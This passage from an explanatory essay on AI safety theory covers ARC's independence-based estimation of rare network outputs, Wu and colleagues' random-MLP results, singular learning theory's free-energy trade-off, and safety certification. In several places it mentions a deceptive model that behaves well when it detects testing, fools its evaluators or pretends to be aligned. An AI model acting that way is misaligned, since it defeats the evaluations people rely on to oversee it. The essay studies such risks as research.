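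Measuring how well a world model predicts on average does not solve this. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback and persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn world models suited to formal analysis, and cites existing methods for measuring the gap between such a simplified model and the real dynamics. These measurements help, but they describe only the situations in which they were made.

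Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce what the world model must get right. For human behaviour, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one, so that nobody has to predict which will occur. For vehicles, they suggest monitors that check during driving whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if not. They expect the earliest successes in problems that need only a small world model, such as building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

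### A default estimate, revised when someone finds a correlation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for something between a proof and a guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) observe in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot calculate. For example, if they know nothing about how X and Y are related, they estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. If someone later points out a correlation, they revise the estimate.

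Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. There are 78,498 primes below one million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 7.85%. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 0.0785² × 1,000,000, or 6,160, twin prime pairs. But when x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 12,320. It is also divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to 9,240. Similar corrections for all larger primes bring the estimate to about 8,140, compared with the true number of 8,169.

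The default can also fail completely. For x and x + 1 it again gives 6,160 pairs, but one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, so the only such pair of primes is 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes a set of arguments like these and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as giving the same answer regardless of the order of the arguments, but know of no algorithm with all six. They do not expect every valid argument to improve the estimate. In the twin primes example, the correction for odd numbers is valid, but it changes an estimate that was 2,000 too low into one that is more than 4,000 too high. Someone could therefore mislead the algorithm by choosing which valid arguments to present.

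Physicists make the same kind of independence assumption in the cavity method, and it led to a wrong formula for matrix factorization in 2016. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expect such failures. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, accepts that nobody may ever prove the independence assumptions in an estimate. He argues that whenever one is false, some further argument explains the failure and would correct the estimate. The matrix factorization failure fits this view because it did have an explanation. But specialists took about four years to notice the flaw, and a developer who relied on such an estimate in the meantime would have had the wrong number.

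### Rare outputs and network averages

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a simple example of estimating a probability too small to measure directly in practice. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, each true on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but three million are enough to estimate the separate probabilities. ARC hopes to apply this reasoning to the probability that a network does something catastrophic, and then to train the network until the estimate is acceptably small.

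The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one input in a billion triggers all three through a common cause, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and three million samples would almost certainly not include such an input. ARC therefore wants to establish independence by analyzing the network's internal structure, and its researchers refuse to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If their default estimate of an average output is 0 and the network outputs 1 on all of a hundred tested inputs, they add only the contribution of those hundred inputs, whereas ordinary sampling would give an average of 1. They are this cautious because a deceptive system might behave well exactly when it detects a test.

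The early evidence was unfavourable to estimates that assume independence. Wu and Hilton estimated how often three small language models, with one, two and four layers, would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) on random input. They used 2³² samples to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The method based on independence splits the network's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. It was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the bias this search introduces.

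In *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, called this a negative but inconclusive result for the agenda. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the approach because a search for an input that produces a given output can fail. They give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

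*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) examined the independence assumption on the same models. Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, if a point is equally likely to be at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), its coordinates are uncorrelated but never both nonzero. Recombining them as if they were independent makes both nonzero a quarter of the time. In the language models, the recombination method mostly overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events. An alternative that moves towards the rare event in stages had less bias, but it relies on a fitted distribution with its own independence assumption, and its estimates were sometimes far too low.

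The staged method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because most of its errors were overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that overestimates may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks, and that the less biased method suits applications where false alarms are a serious problem.

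ARC has had more success on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it. They start from the known means and covariances of the inputs, then work layer by layer, calculating the means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, this method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

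In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The experiments also covered rare events, estimating how often an output would exceed 3. With a computing budget equal to 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about one in 570,000.

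Here, work on a proof improved the method. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so a rough approximation is good enough, but a neuron's variance does not shrink, and errors in it persist in wide networks. Wu and colleagues found this in their theoretical error analysis and changed the algorithm to treat terms like the variance separately. When they removed this change and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

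The theorem still describes typical cases. It bounds the squared error averaged over random weights, which implies only that at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error above 100 times that average. Trained weights are far from random. The theorem also assumes polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover the ReLU networks in the experiments or whether an output exceeds 3. The results on rare events are therefore only experimental.

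Extending the approach to trained networks is the main unsolved problem. ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, partly because cryptographers believe that a finished program can hide how it works. Winer admits that his group does not fully understand any non-trivial example of this, and says that continued failure on simple ones would be "a huge red flag". In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi explains why he became sceptical. One of his objections is that an explanation of limited size cannot cover everything a network does, and nobody knows how to decide what it should cover.

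### Singular learning theory and gradient descent

Physics-style theories of training are instead meant to describe how a network changes as it learns. The one alignment researchers discuss most is singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. It applies to models, including neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

Its central formula describes a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples. The probability that this learner assigns to a region of weight space is proportional to exp(−F), with

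F ≈ nL + λ log n.

F is a free energy with the sign reversed and without the division by system size. L is the lowest average loss on the examples for any weights in the region. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be tuned, because the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ. With a single weight w, a loss of w² gives λ = 1/2, and the flatter w⁴ gives λ = 1/4.

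Suppose one region has L = 0.101 and λ = 5, and another has L = 0.100 and λ = 20. With 10,000 examples, the learner almost certainly ends up with the simpler solution, although its loss is slightly higher. At about 180,000 examples the two values of F are equal, and beyond that the learner switches to the more complex solution. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) uses this trade-off to explain why large networks do not simply memorize their data. A network with a billion weights can have a much smaller λ than that number suggests.

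Watanabe's theorems concern the Bayesian learner. They establish the formula for F and show that the learner's average error on new data exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n. They assume that the examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution, that the model is sufficiently smooth and stays fixed as n grows, and that new data come from the same distribution as the old.

The theorems describe a Bayesian learner, but nobody trains a large network that way. Applying them to gradient descent assumes that training ends up in the regions a Bayesian learner prefers. A Bayesian learner can move from one solution to another as soon as their values of F cross, but gradient descent has to find a path between them. Even the sampler Barbier and his co-authors designed to imitate Bayesian learning got stuck in the wrong phase for ReLU neurons. A second assumption is that training steps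 can substitute for examples. The theorems describe a switch that happens as the number of examples grows, while engineers watch a network change as it takes more steps.

Hoogland acknowledges the gap. He treats Bayesian learning as an idealized model of gradient descent and recommends testing its predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. The theorem about λ/n also does not address his main safety worry, which is that two networks may behave identically on all the training data but differently in deployment, and one of them may be pretending to be aligned. He hopes to tell them apart by their internal structure, and to control that structure by choosing the training data.

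### What different claims require

An explanation needs a test that could show the proposed cause to be wrong. In phase retrieval, for example, the algorithm worked even though the usual explanation for its success was false. The strongest test is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the effect disappears, as Wu and colleagues did with their treatment of variances. Hoogland wants experiments on real networks to check the Bayesian account. Simon and colleagues also rely on experiments, and they hope learning mechanics will eventually give AI safety rigorous foundations. A proof can then establish that the explanation works in a simplified model.

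Choosing an experiment requires the least support. Suppose a safety team can examine 50 of 1,000 types of input. An unproved estimate that ranks them is useful if testing its top 50 reveals more failures than testing a random 50, and a bad ranking wastes one round of testing. The danger is that the team will treat the 950 unexamined types as safe, an inference that ARC's researchers refuse to make.

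Forecasting a change during training is harder than explaining it afterwards. In the example with two regions, calculating that the switch happens at 180,000 examples requires L and λ for the second solution, which the network has not found yet. To warn of a dangerous change, researchers need a way to estimate these values in advance. They then need a record of forecasts made before the event on networks trained by gradient descent, including false alarms and misses, and a stronger theorem about Bayesian learners would not replace that record.

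Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently risky systems to bear the burden of proof when a deployment is certified. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Hoogland compares AI to steam engines. After a boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended stronger iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before thermodynamics explained how the engines worked. Both examples support the value of theory, but engineers trusted these physical theories because of measurements. The steam engines also show that useful safety rules can come before the theory.

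ARC's standard for certification would be weaker than a proof about one system. *Competing with sampling* aims for estimates that are guaranteed to be accurate on average over the randomness of training. That might satisfy a regulator who oversees many similar systems, but the system about to be deployed could still be an exception. Winer would also accept ordinary sampling for facts about the outside world, such as how often users ask for help with homework, but he rejects it for the model itself, which, unlike the outside world, may have been trained to fool its evaluators.

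The proof-based approach and ARC's can both underestimate risk when they miss a shared cause of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant parts fail independently, each at most once in n uses, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Suppose a car's camera and laser sensor each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss it once in a million times. But if 1% of the camera's failures come from heavy fog that also blinds the laser, the joint rate is at least one in 100,000. A verifier would accept the one-in-a-million figure as a valid consequence of a world model without fog, and ARC's estimator would produce it by default. The figure stays at least ten times too low until someone learns about the fog and accounts for it.
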